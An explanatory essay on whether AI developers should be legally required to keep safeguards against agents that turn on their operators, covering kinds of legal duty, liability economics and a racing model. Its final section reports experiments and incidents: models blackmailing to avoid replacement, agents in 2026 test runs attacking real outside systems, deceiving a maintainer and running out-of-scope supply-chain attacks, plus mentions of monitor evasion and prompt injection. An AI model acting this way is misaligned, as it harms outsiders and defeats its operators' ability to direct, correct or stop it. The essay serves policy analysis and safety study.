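# Whether AI developers should be legally required to keep safeguards against systems that turn on their operators

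## What the duty would cover

AI developers are companies that train AI models. The largest, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also use their models internally, often before releasing them. Much of that work is done by agents, which are models that use tools (such as a web browser, command line or email account) to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. A system's operator is whoever runs it and has the right to direct and stop it, which in the cases at issue is usually the developer.

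In 2026 some AI agents acted against their operators' instructions on real outside systems. In July, for example, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lawmakers in several countries have since proposed requiring developers to keep safeguards against such conduct. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons cites agents that broke out of test environments and reached government systems, and recommends a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. The proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Several US laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training.

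### What it means for a system to turn on its operator

"Turning on their operators" is shorthand for conduct technically called misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its developer intended. The term doesn't imply consciousness or malice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which over 100 experts contributed, defines even "deception" purely by a system's observable outputs and their effects. In one of its examples of misalignment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The same sort of failure could do real damage if an agent had access to a company's servers. A duty worded around what the system did would cover that case without anyone having to settle what the system "wanted".

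*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misalignment from misuse and mistakes. In misuse, a user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, as when a hacker uses a model to attack a power station. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system "knowingly" causes harm that the developer did not intend. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include learned bias and harm that the model does not try to hide.

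The distinction between misuse, mistakes and misalignment matters for law because each requires different safeguards. A developer guards against misuse by vetting its customers and training the model to refuse harmful requests, and against mistakes through ordinary safety engineering. To guard against misalignment, it has to treat its own system as a possible source of harm. A company could screen its customers very well and still have no safeguards against misalignment.

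Some cases are hard to classify. Someone can hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading the page starts to follow them, an attack called prompt injection. An outsider is responsible, but the operator sees an agent that disobeys. A workable duty would probably cover hijacked agents too, since tight permissions and a working off-switch help whether or not an outsider caused the disobedience.

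Loss of control is harder to define. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed the definitions in the AI literature and found no consensus that a policymaker could use. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. That definition would exclude an agent that broke into a stranger's network if its developer stopped it two days later. A wider definition suits a legal duty better, one that covers any case where the operator can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system, whether temporarily or permanently. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also counts "accidental" cases, such as a society that has depended on AI for so long that it cannot agree to switch it off, but safeguards inside one company would do little about those.

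### The safeguards, and when they apply

A safeguard is any measure that makes misaligned action less likely, less harmful, or easier to detect and stop. Shah and colleagues group these measures into two lines of defence. The developer first tries to train a model that does not pursue the wrong goals. Because that training may fail, the developer also limits the harm the model could do, much as a bank limits what any one clerk can do alone.

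| Safeguard | What the developer does | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Shapes the model's conduct with examples and rewards | Training, with effects at every later stage |
| Isolation | Runs the agent in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to outside systems | Training exercises and testing |
| Limits on permissions | Withholds accounts, money, network access or the right to run code unless the task needs them | Testing, internal deployment, release |
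| Monitoring | Has people or software review the agent's actions, and flag or block suspect ones | Wherever the agent acts |
| Shutdown | Keeps the means to halt every running copy and cancel its passwords and keys | Wherever the agent acts |
| Incident response | Settles beforehand who investigates, who warns outsiders and what gets switched off | After a failure at any stage |

The industry itself acknowledges that none of these safeguards is dependable alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, surveyed its members' practices in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025). The survey lists as an open question whether training can reliably give a model goals that persist, and notes that a few dozen harmful examples in later training can sometimes undo the earlier work. Some models have also evaded monitoring in laboratory experiments. Members therefore combine several measures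 and test them both singly and together.

Permissions deserve more attention than they usually get, because they are the part the operator controls most fully. Bengio and colleagues distinguish an agent's access (the channels through which it can affect the world) from its permissions (what it has authority to do there), and add a third factor, how critical the surrounding systems are. A customer-service chatbot and an agent with cloud-computing privileges may run on the same model, but only the agent could rent new machines or copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) elsewhere.

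Incident response also depends on what has gone wrong. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends something like a circuit breaker for accidental loss of control, and escalating responses when a system works against the people trying to contain it.

Most of the items in the table's right-hand column apply before release, the stage the law has traditionally regulated least. In Britain, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, existing laws apply to AI mainly at the point of deployment and leave responsibility with users rather than designers. That approach works tolerably for a product like a toaster, which can't hurt a customer until it is sold, but an AI agent can break into a third party's computers during a test, before any customer is involved.

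Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, increases the risk further. Frontier companies use their newest models in-house for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Such models may be much more capable than any public model. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, from the think tank IAPS, describes possible future cases in which a model could run unauthorised copies of itself on company servers, leak itself outside the company, or corrupt the development of its successors. The last risk arises only in work done inside a laboratory, and its effects might not appear until the next generation of models.

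*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines an internally deployed model by whether it does "privileged tasks" such as AI research, making training data or evaluating other models. A model already on public sale can do all of these, so a duty limited to unreleased models would not cover it.

The wording of existing law may be less of an obstacle than one would expect. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, examined over 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. That reading is not certain, so a new statute would do better to name the stages it covers. Australia's government intends to do so. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Piper Alderman,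 the government's November 2026 plan would require security controls across all stages of development and deployment.

### From disclosure to licences

Legislators can choose among several kinds of duty, which differ mainly in who decides what the safeguards will be. A hypothetical developer, Marlpit, has just finished training a new model and plans to have two thousand copies work on the company's research code for two months before it sells access. An engineer will look over the logs each morning.

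The lightest option is a disclosure duty, which requires a developer only to publish or report what it does. Charnock and colleagues drew up questions that such a report could answer, including whether models run for seconds, hours or days without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tried to get its own model past its monitors. Marlpit would comply by truthfully reporting that it reviews one change in twenty and has never tested its monitors. Any pressure to improve would come from the people who read the report. Charnock and colleagues think that pressure is worth having, partly because a disclosure leaves a record against which others can check later claims. They also concede that details about safeguards could help an adversary, or a misaligned model, evade them. They therefore propose a public summary, with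 the sensitive parts going only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

A management-based rule goes further by requiring the firm to write its own risk plan and follow it. Several developers already publish similar plans, called safety frameworks, which link levels of model capability to the safeguards the company will apply. Under such a rule, Marlpit would have to work out what two thousand agents could do to its systems and to other people's, write down its precautions and keep to them. If the plan requires a human to review every change and the reviewers give up in the third week, Marlpit has broken the law. The weakness of this rule is that Marlpit writes the plan, so it could promise little and still comply, unless a regulator has the power to reject the plan.

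A performance rule sets a result and leaves the means to the firm. It might require the operator to be able to halt every copy within five minutes, which Marlpit could demonstrate with a drill. Or it might forbid agents to enter any computer system without authorisation. Marlpit would struggle to demonstrate compliance with the second rule in advance, because it would have to account for everything two thousand agents might do in two months, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly distinguish tests from real use. The company would probably have to offer a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

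With prescribed measures, the legislature or a regulator writes the list of safeguards itself. Marlpit would have to cut its test environment off from the internet, keep full logs and install a shutdown mechanism. An inspector could check most of that in an afternoon. The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that some bipartisan bills in the US Congress would require mechanisms to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. The drawback is that lists become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum expects some of today's measures to become less effective and new ones to replace them, but Marlpit would have to maintain the old ones until the law was amended.

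Under a licence, Marlpit may not begin until a regulator agrees. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. The first resembles the approval a drug needs before sale. For the second, the paper points to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need even for test flights. The difference matters for Marlpit because a licence for wide deployment would not cover its two months of internal work. Anderljung and colleagues consider licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests potential large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and they thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. By November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading developer, was asking for something close to licensing. He proposed mandatory risk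 assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, and government authority to block unsafe ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

This ordering from weak to strong is rough, because a performance rule with ruinous fines could constrain Marlpit more than a licence that an understaffed office approves the same day. Legislators can also combine the instruments, and can add independent verification to any of them. An outside body would then have access to the developer's models or safeguards and assess them. According to Tam, Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028.

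Reasonable care, a common proposal, has no fixed place on the scale. This legal standard requires the precautions a sensible party would take, given the cost and the risk. US senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, as Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Marlpit would then have to persuade an official that a morning check of the logs was enough for two thousand agents. It would have no list to follow or fixed result to meet, and it would not know beforehand what the official would accept.

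Courts can apply the same standard after harm occurs. Under this alternative to the duties above, the law requires nothing in advance and makes developers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a Marlpit agent breaks into a hospital's network and the hospital sues. The court decides whether Marlpit took reasonable care or, under strict liability, only whether its agent did the damage. Officials don't need to know in advance which safeguards work, and Marlpit, which knows its systems best, has a reason to find out.

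Liability still leaves gaps. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility for harm by agents is hard to attribute, especially when several interact and nobody can tell which one failed. Near misses and unnoticed break-ins don't lead to lawsuits. If the agents sabotage Marlpit's own research, no outsider has a claim, at least until the damaged successor model reaches other people. The Commons committee recommends work on both liability and prior duties.

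### What a case for a duty has to establish

Anyone who argues for one of these duties takes on four claims.

- The danger is real. Bengio and colleagues found that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others consider it likely enough to merit attention given how severe it could be. Writing in February 2026, before the July break-in, they judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of it in their narrow sense. A duty aimed at lesser failures needs less proof than one aimed at catastrophe, but it still needs some.
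- Developers will do too little unprompted. Marlpit has every reason to stop agents from wrecking its own servers. Whether it will spend as much to protect a hospital it has never heard of, with a competitor about to release, is another matter.
- Someone can define adequate safeguards and check for them. Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to assess at what point a model is likely enough to undermine control to warrant mandatory measures.
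- The benefits exceed the costs. Anderljung and colleagues name several of the costs: rules that harden too early, burdens that fall on safety research itself, and an advantage for established firms over newcomers.

The duties depend on these claims to different degrees. A disclosure duty needs very little of the third, because Marlpit can describe safeguards that nobody yet knows how to grade, but a performance rule is nearly meaningless without it. A licence needs the strongest evidence on the danger and the costs, because it delays work that may turn out to be harmless. The timing of any of these duties presents what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": early rules may entrench measures that do not work, and rules that wait for conclusive data may come after the harm.

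## Theoretical arguments for and against a duty

One argument against a legal duty is that developers already want these safeguards for their own protection. A system that turns on its developer, for example by sabotaging research or leaking a model, usually harms the company before it harms anyone else. A law requiring safeguards therefore seems unnecessary. This objection is mostly right for harm that stays inside the company.

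The argument that self-interest will lead developers to keep safeguards fails when the harm falls on other people. Suppose that Marlpit, the hypothetical developer, can buy a safeguard for $4 million a year that lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss by 0.1 percentage points. The safeguard reduces the expected loss (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability) by $10 million a year, so society gains $6 million a year after paying for it. But Marlpit counts only the losses it would bear itself. If it would bear a fifth of the loss, and hospitals and banks the rest, the safeguard saves Marlpit $2 million a year and costs it $4 million, so Marlpit has a financial reason not to buy it.

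With these numbers, Marlpit would buy the safeguard without a legal duty at any price below $2 million, and above $10 million the safeguard would not be worth buying on cost grounds. A duty changes the outcome only at prices between those two figures. For real developers, the size of that range depends on how much of the harm they would end up paying for through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to their own systems. If Marlpit expected to bear more than two-fifths of the loss, it would buy the $4 million safeguard without a legal duty.

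### A race between developers

Competition can make developers less careful. Lawfare's *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) warned that one frontier company's irresponsible practices could weaken other companies' incentives to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) had already presented a small mathematical model of a similar concern.

In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team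 doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all n teams have chosen the same safety level s. If one team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the reduction divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. It also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one case in n. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en), so the teams stop reducing safety at that level. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

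Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

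The percentages are worthless as forecasts because nobody knows the real values of μ and e. The more important result is that a team in this model cuts safety even though it suffers a disaster as fully as anyone else. The shopkeeper argument can therefore fail even when the developer bears the whole loss.

In all three versions of the race, the most capable team wins even when teams cut precautions, just as it would if every team took full precautions. A rule that held every team to full safety would remove the risk without changing the order of finish, and every team would be better off. Without the rule, no team gains by being more careful if the others don't change what they do.

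The table's columns are also relevant to disclosure duties. In every row, the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. This result does not apply to publishing safeguards. A legislator who took it seriously would require developers to report their precautions, but would be warier of requiring them to announce how far ahead they are.

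Several assumptions limit the model. It describes a race with one finish line and one winner, and assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested. It also assumes that every precaution slows a developer down. Some safeguards help a developer compete, because customers prefer an agent that does what they ask. The model therefore applies best to measures that slow work down and that customers never see, such as human review of an agent's changes to research code.

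### Lawsuits or rules

If victims always sued and developers could always pay, Marlpit would face the full $10 billion and would buy its safeguard without any rule. Lawmakers therefore need a reason to prefer rules to lawsuits. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (1983) set out the standard way of choosing between them, based on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing harm can pay for it, whether that party might avoid being sued, and what each system costs to administer.

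Developers know what their AI agents do from day to day and regulators don't, which mostly favours relying on lawsuits over regulation. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows that a regulator who can't tell firms apart has to set one standard for the average risk, which demands too much of the safer firms and too little of the more dangerous ones. However, Shavell also considers a case where the regulator knows something that firms don't, and this may partly apply to AI. Anderljung and colleagues note that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected, so a developer may know less about its own model than expected. A regulator who received incident reports from every laboratory could see a pattern that no single laboratory would.

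Developers' limited ability to pay damages favours setting rules rather than relying on liability alone, at least for the largest harms. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. The biggest AI developers could survive a $10 billion judgment. They and the cloud companies that supply their computing power are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new systems. But none of them could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The law professor Gabriel Weil wrote in Noema that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

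The choice of liability rule can reduce this problem. Suppose Marlpit has only $2 billion, and its safeguard lowers the yearly chance of the $10 billion loss from three in a thousand to two in a thousand. Under strict liability, where care is no defence, skipping the safeguard costs Marlpit $6 million a year in expected damages. Buying it costs $8 million, half for the safeguard and half in remaining expected damages, so Marlpit skips it. Under the negligence rule, a developer that took reasonable care owes nothing. If courts count the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it costs Marlpit only $4 million while skipping it still costs $6 million, so Marlpit buys it. Shavell proved the general result and also showed that a firm with few enough assets will act negligently under either rule.

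For agents, escaping suit is probably the more serious weakness, because their break-ins are so hard to notice and trace. In Shavell's model, a firm with assets y that faces suit with probability q treats a harm h as if it were only q times the smaller of h and y. If Marlpit had $4 billion and an even chance of escaping suit, it would treat the $10 billion loss as a $2 billion one, which is the fifth assumed at the start. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out the textbook remedy, which is to multiply damages by 1/q. If victims sued in one case out of five, courts would award $50 billion for a $10 billion harm, and Marlpit couldn't pay that either.

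Administrative costs are a reason to prefer lawsuits to regulation, though a weaker one for AI than for most risks. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, bases the case for negligence on the fact that courts act only after harm, whereas inspectors have to work all year. But when lawsuits do happen, they cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives, according to estimates Shavell cites. And because only a handful of companies build frontier models, inspecting them all would take far less work than inspecting every factory or driver.

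Together, the four considerations support using both liability and a rule. Shavell found that when lawsuits give firms some incentive but too little, the best policy combines the two, with a laxer rule than would be needed without liability. The threat of suit pushes the riskier firms beyond the minimum. This applies to a break-in with an identifiable victim and a solvent developer. When the threat is very weak, as it is for a catastrophe, liability adds nothing and prevention depends entirely on the rule.

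### Weil's proposal to repair liability

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would rather rely on reformed tort liability than on such a duty. He accepts that no court could collect damages after a true catastrophe, so he proposes collecting them earlier, from near misses. When a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done vastly more, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the system risked.

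Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives patients to recruit them, and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, for which the developers and deployers owe $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each patient therefore receives another $20 million. Weil would combine these awards with strict liability and with compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise the capital to cover itself could not deploy. Weil admits that the insurance requirement is a hybrid of liability and prior regulation.

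Making firms pay for whatever risk they create has an advantage over prescribing a list of measures, because it gives them a reason to invent better safeguards instead of only complying with the list. Weil also argues that a jury is better placed than a regulator to judge the risk, because the jury does so after a particular system has failed in a particular way.

Weil himself lists most of the legal obstacles, which are considerable. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award a high multiple of the actual harm, which in his example is 200. He believes that legislation could remove both obstacles. A harder problem is that the scheme depends on near misses that harm someone who then sues. If small failures are rare, a developer can ignore the threat of punitive damages. In the online discussion *Tort Law Can Play an Important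 Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also conceded that companies might work to eliminate the small failures without doing much about the catastrophic risk behind them.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, a drawback he thinks no change to the liability rules can cure. If Marlpit tests whether its agents can slip past its monitors and finds that they can, the hospital's lawyers could use the result against it, which gives Marlpit a reason not to run the test. Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability, and would let a case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model's behaviour closely resembles an intentional wrong. But because society relies on developers to discover these risks, he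 concludes that regulation before harm occurs is urgently needed, with government or neutral experts empowered to make sure that developers look for them. That division of labour seems right to me only if the law leaves Weil's incentive in place, so that Marlpit has a reason to act on the results of the tests it is required to run.

### Risk without consent

The economic argument, which weighs the hospital's loss against Marlpit's costs, is open to a moral objection. The patients never agreed to run a risk for Marlpit's benefit, most of them have never heard of the company, and damages do nothing for anyone who has died. On this view, Marlpit owes them precautions even if the safeguard costs more than it saves, for instance if it costs $12 million a year and saves only $10 million.

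A strict ban on imposing risk without consent would forbid driving. Societies instead decide collectively which risks to allow and what precautions to require, so drivers may expose pedestrians to a small risk if their brakes work. Without a legal duty, each AI developer makes that decision alone on everyone's behalf. The moral argument therefore supports public rules, and also disclosure, since people can't object to a risk they don't know about. It doesn't settle how strict the rules should be, because people who would benefit from AI have a claim too. Anderljung and colleagues mention medical and legal services for more people at lower cost, and the people who would gain these services haven't agreed to wait for them.

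### Objections to rules

Weil objects to prescriptive rules mainly because they would come too early. Nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable systems safe, he argues, so no regulator can specify measures that would ensure it, short of banning models above some level of capability. This is a strong argument against a long list of technical requirements, but a weaker one against requiring developers to be able to halt every running copy of an agent, an ability that will probably stay useful whatever the next models are like. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2023 by proposing a process for setting standards instead of a finished code. Developers, officials and outside experts would set standards and revise them quickly, developers would register and report so that regulators could see what they were doing, and an authority would enforce the standards. It is doubtful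 that the revisions would be quick enough, since few regulators have revised rules at the pace of AI development.

A developer might also comply only on paper. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Marlpit could likewise produce a polished risk plan that its engineers never read. The paper recommends that firms document the trade-offs they made and their reasons, which are harder to fake than a ticked box. I think drills and surprise inspections would help more, because inspectors can see whether a shutdown test stops the agents. The objection is therefore stronger against duties to document than against duties that an outsider can test.

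Established companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves. The paper by Anderljung and colleagues, which raised the possibility of licences, had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though it didn't represent their employers' views. A start-up could reasonably object to its largest competitors' staff helping to design its licence. In the racing model, fewer teams usually means less danger, so a rule that drove out newcomers might improve safety while harming everyone who buys AI. A legislature can reduce the problem by requiring results that any competent firm could achieve in its own way, and by including newcomers and independent researchers whenever officials set standards. Some of the problem would remain, because the firms being regulated will always know the most about the technology.

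A legal duty would also cost small companies more relative to their revenue. A $4 million safeguard takes 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Thresholds such as 10^26 computing operations exempt most small developers. Exemptions should still depend on danger rather than company size, because Shavell's analysis implies that the firms with the fewest assets have the weakest reason to take care. Rules can even help new firms. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make errors, that unpredictable lawsuits deter firms from entering a market, and that clear safety standards can encourage entry if compliance reduces or removes liability. But if compliance removes liability entirely, firms lose their reason to do more than the standard requires.

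Open-weight developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it. Other people then become the operators, and the developer can't monitor or stop their copies. A duty to monitor every running copy would therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights, but a duty limited to training, testing and the developer's own use of the model would not. Weil thinks some direct regulation of open release may be justified because liability can't cover its indirect effects, such as helping a rival catch up and so pushing everyone else to move faster.

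The objection politicians raise most readily is that if only American developers must slow down, a less careful developer elsewhere will get there first. Weil concedes that liability in one country doesn't answer this. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out this case, but it can be calculated from their assumptions. Suppose e and μ are both 1, neither team knows its own or the other's capability, and a law holds only one of two teams to full safety. The unregulated team does best by choosing a safety level of about 0.82, and it then wins two races in three. Yet the chance of disaster falls from 50% without the law to about 12% with it, because the unregulated team is soon far enough ahead that further cuts to safety would hurt its prospects more than help them. The regulated team also benefits. It wins less often, but its AI always works when it wins, so its chance of ending up with a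 working AI rises from one in four to one in three.

This calculation assumes that the free team sees the law, believes it, and fears a disaster as much as anyone. A government that feared a rival's victory more than a disaster would reject this reasoning, and the model leaves out enmity that strong. Still, the calculation refutes the claim that one country's safeguards are futile unless every other country adopts them. An agreement between governments would do better, since it removes the remaining risk in the model.

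The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge the premise that AI needs special treatment. They regard it as a normal technology that will spread slowly through the economy because organisations adopt risky tools with caution, and they doubt that speculative dangers should drive policy. They think people can control powerful systems even without solving the problem of giving them the right goals. That is a good reason to resist a licence for every new model, but it hardly counts against a duty to limit permissions and keep a working off-switch, since both are forms of the control they rely on. Slow adoption also gives less protection inside a laboratory. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to trust an agent with patient records, but Marlpit can put two thousand agents to work the day after training ends.

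### Whether safeguards could make things worse

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne attack the assumption that safeguards help. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will let her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Anyone who gives it to her causes her to fall from a greater height.

Their argument about AI has the same structure. A safety failure, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will occur at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be. Safety measures postpone the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when that failure happens. One shouldn't do what one expects to make things worse, so one shouldn't provide the safety measures.

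The obvious reply is that failure is not certain. Suppose that without safeguards a failure is certain to kill 10,000 people, and that with them a failure would kill a million but may never happen. The safeguards then save lives in expectation as long as they keep the chance of the larger failure below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety will not reach such levels and stay there. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve the closer one comes to it, while causing destruction takes no precision. They add that even if safety and danger grow at the same rate, chance will eventually put danger ahead. These are reasons for pessimism, but they fall well short of showing that failure is certain, and the argument works only if it is nearly certain.

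The strength of the argument also depends on what kind of safeguard a law requires. It works best against measures that persuade a company to trust an agent with more power, as training that makes the agent seem reliable might. Cappelen and colleagues allow that some measures both prevent failures and reduce the harm they do, and they don't object to ordinary efforts to limit damage unless these speed up the development of stronger systems. Limits on permissions seem closer to these measures than to ones that build trust, because they restrict the power an agent has when it fails. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the main safety measure many people are asking for is a pause in development, which would stop systems from becoming more powerful. A duty that forbade developers to give agents wider powers until they had shown that their safeguards worked would have a similar but weaker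 effect. Cappelen and colleagues name a ban on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument, and neither would leave the decision to developers.

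## Experiments on whether AI systems act against their operators

The case for a legal duty and most of the objections to it depend partly on whether AI agents act against their operators. Researchers test this by giving a model tools and a task in a staged setting, letting it work alone, and then reading the record of what it did. They repeat a scenario many times to measure how often the model acts against its operator, and change one detail to see whether it affects that rate.

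### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 leading models from several developers. The researchers gave each model a job at a fictional company with a harmless business goal, and let it read sensitive information and send emails on its own. The company then either planned to replace the model with an updated version or changed direction in a way that conflicted with the model's goal.

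Anthropic had already described one such scenario when it released its model Claude Opus 4. In the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, emails implied that an engineer was about to take the model offline and replace it, and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

In the larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every developer acted against the company in at least some cases where that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goal. They resorted to blackmail and corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to actions that could lead to someone's death. Nobody had instructed them to do this, although the researchers had deliberately removed the harmless alternatives. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals was enough to produce the behaviour. In a comparison condition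 with neither, the researchers found no problem, even though the models had access to email and secrets.

Anthropic wrote at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints the passage.

Those 16 models are now old, and good results on developers' own tests have not reliably predicted how newer models behave. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in June 2026 after rating its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an existing model. By September Anthropic was investigating how Mythos 5 and other Claude models had reached real outside systems, and acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment so severe.

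### The British runs of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, came across misalignment while measuring hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff were comparing two simulated computer networks by asking seven models to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. In 10 of the 122 runs, they found a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test between 25 and 28 July. The agents had taken these actions on the live internet, against real people and organisations.

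In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining five models took none in 44 runs, but this is limited reassurance because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that overstepped in one run out of five would have about a one-in-seven chance of completing that many without overstepping. The rate for Mythos 5 is also less certain than 43 runs would suggest, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and materials online, and later agents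 found and used them.

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking). It had also left internet access on so that agents could download tools, which meant that no agent had to escape from a closed environment.

It is harder to say whether the behaviour followed from the instructions. AISI had told the agents to attack, but only the simulated networks. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain how agents could and could not use the internet. It also did not forbid them to deceive people. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

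Nobody asked for the deception, but it served a goal that AISI had set. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", a fair name for granting a wish in a way the person never wanted. The agents did not try to attack AISI's own systems. In the blackmail scenario, the victim was an employee of the company using the model, whereas in July the agents kept working on their operator's task and put outsiders at risk. The July pattern is probably more important for a legal duty, because Marlpit has the least financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders.

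### The September simulation

AISI next studied this kind of attack in a simulation, where it could do no damage. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the test environment had no internet access and that AISI supplied a summary of earlier failed attempts before Astra proposed an attack.

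*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Supply-chain attacks corrupt software that other people rely on. The figures count completed attacks, so they depend on a model's skill as well as its willingness, and a weaker model might try just as often and fail. But AISI also reported more unsanctioned attack activity from Astra overall, so skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

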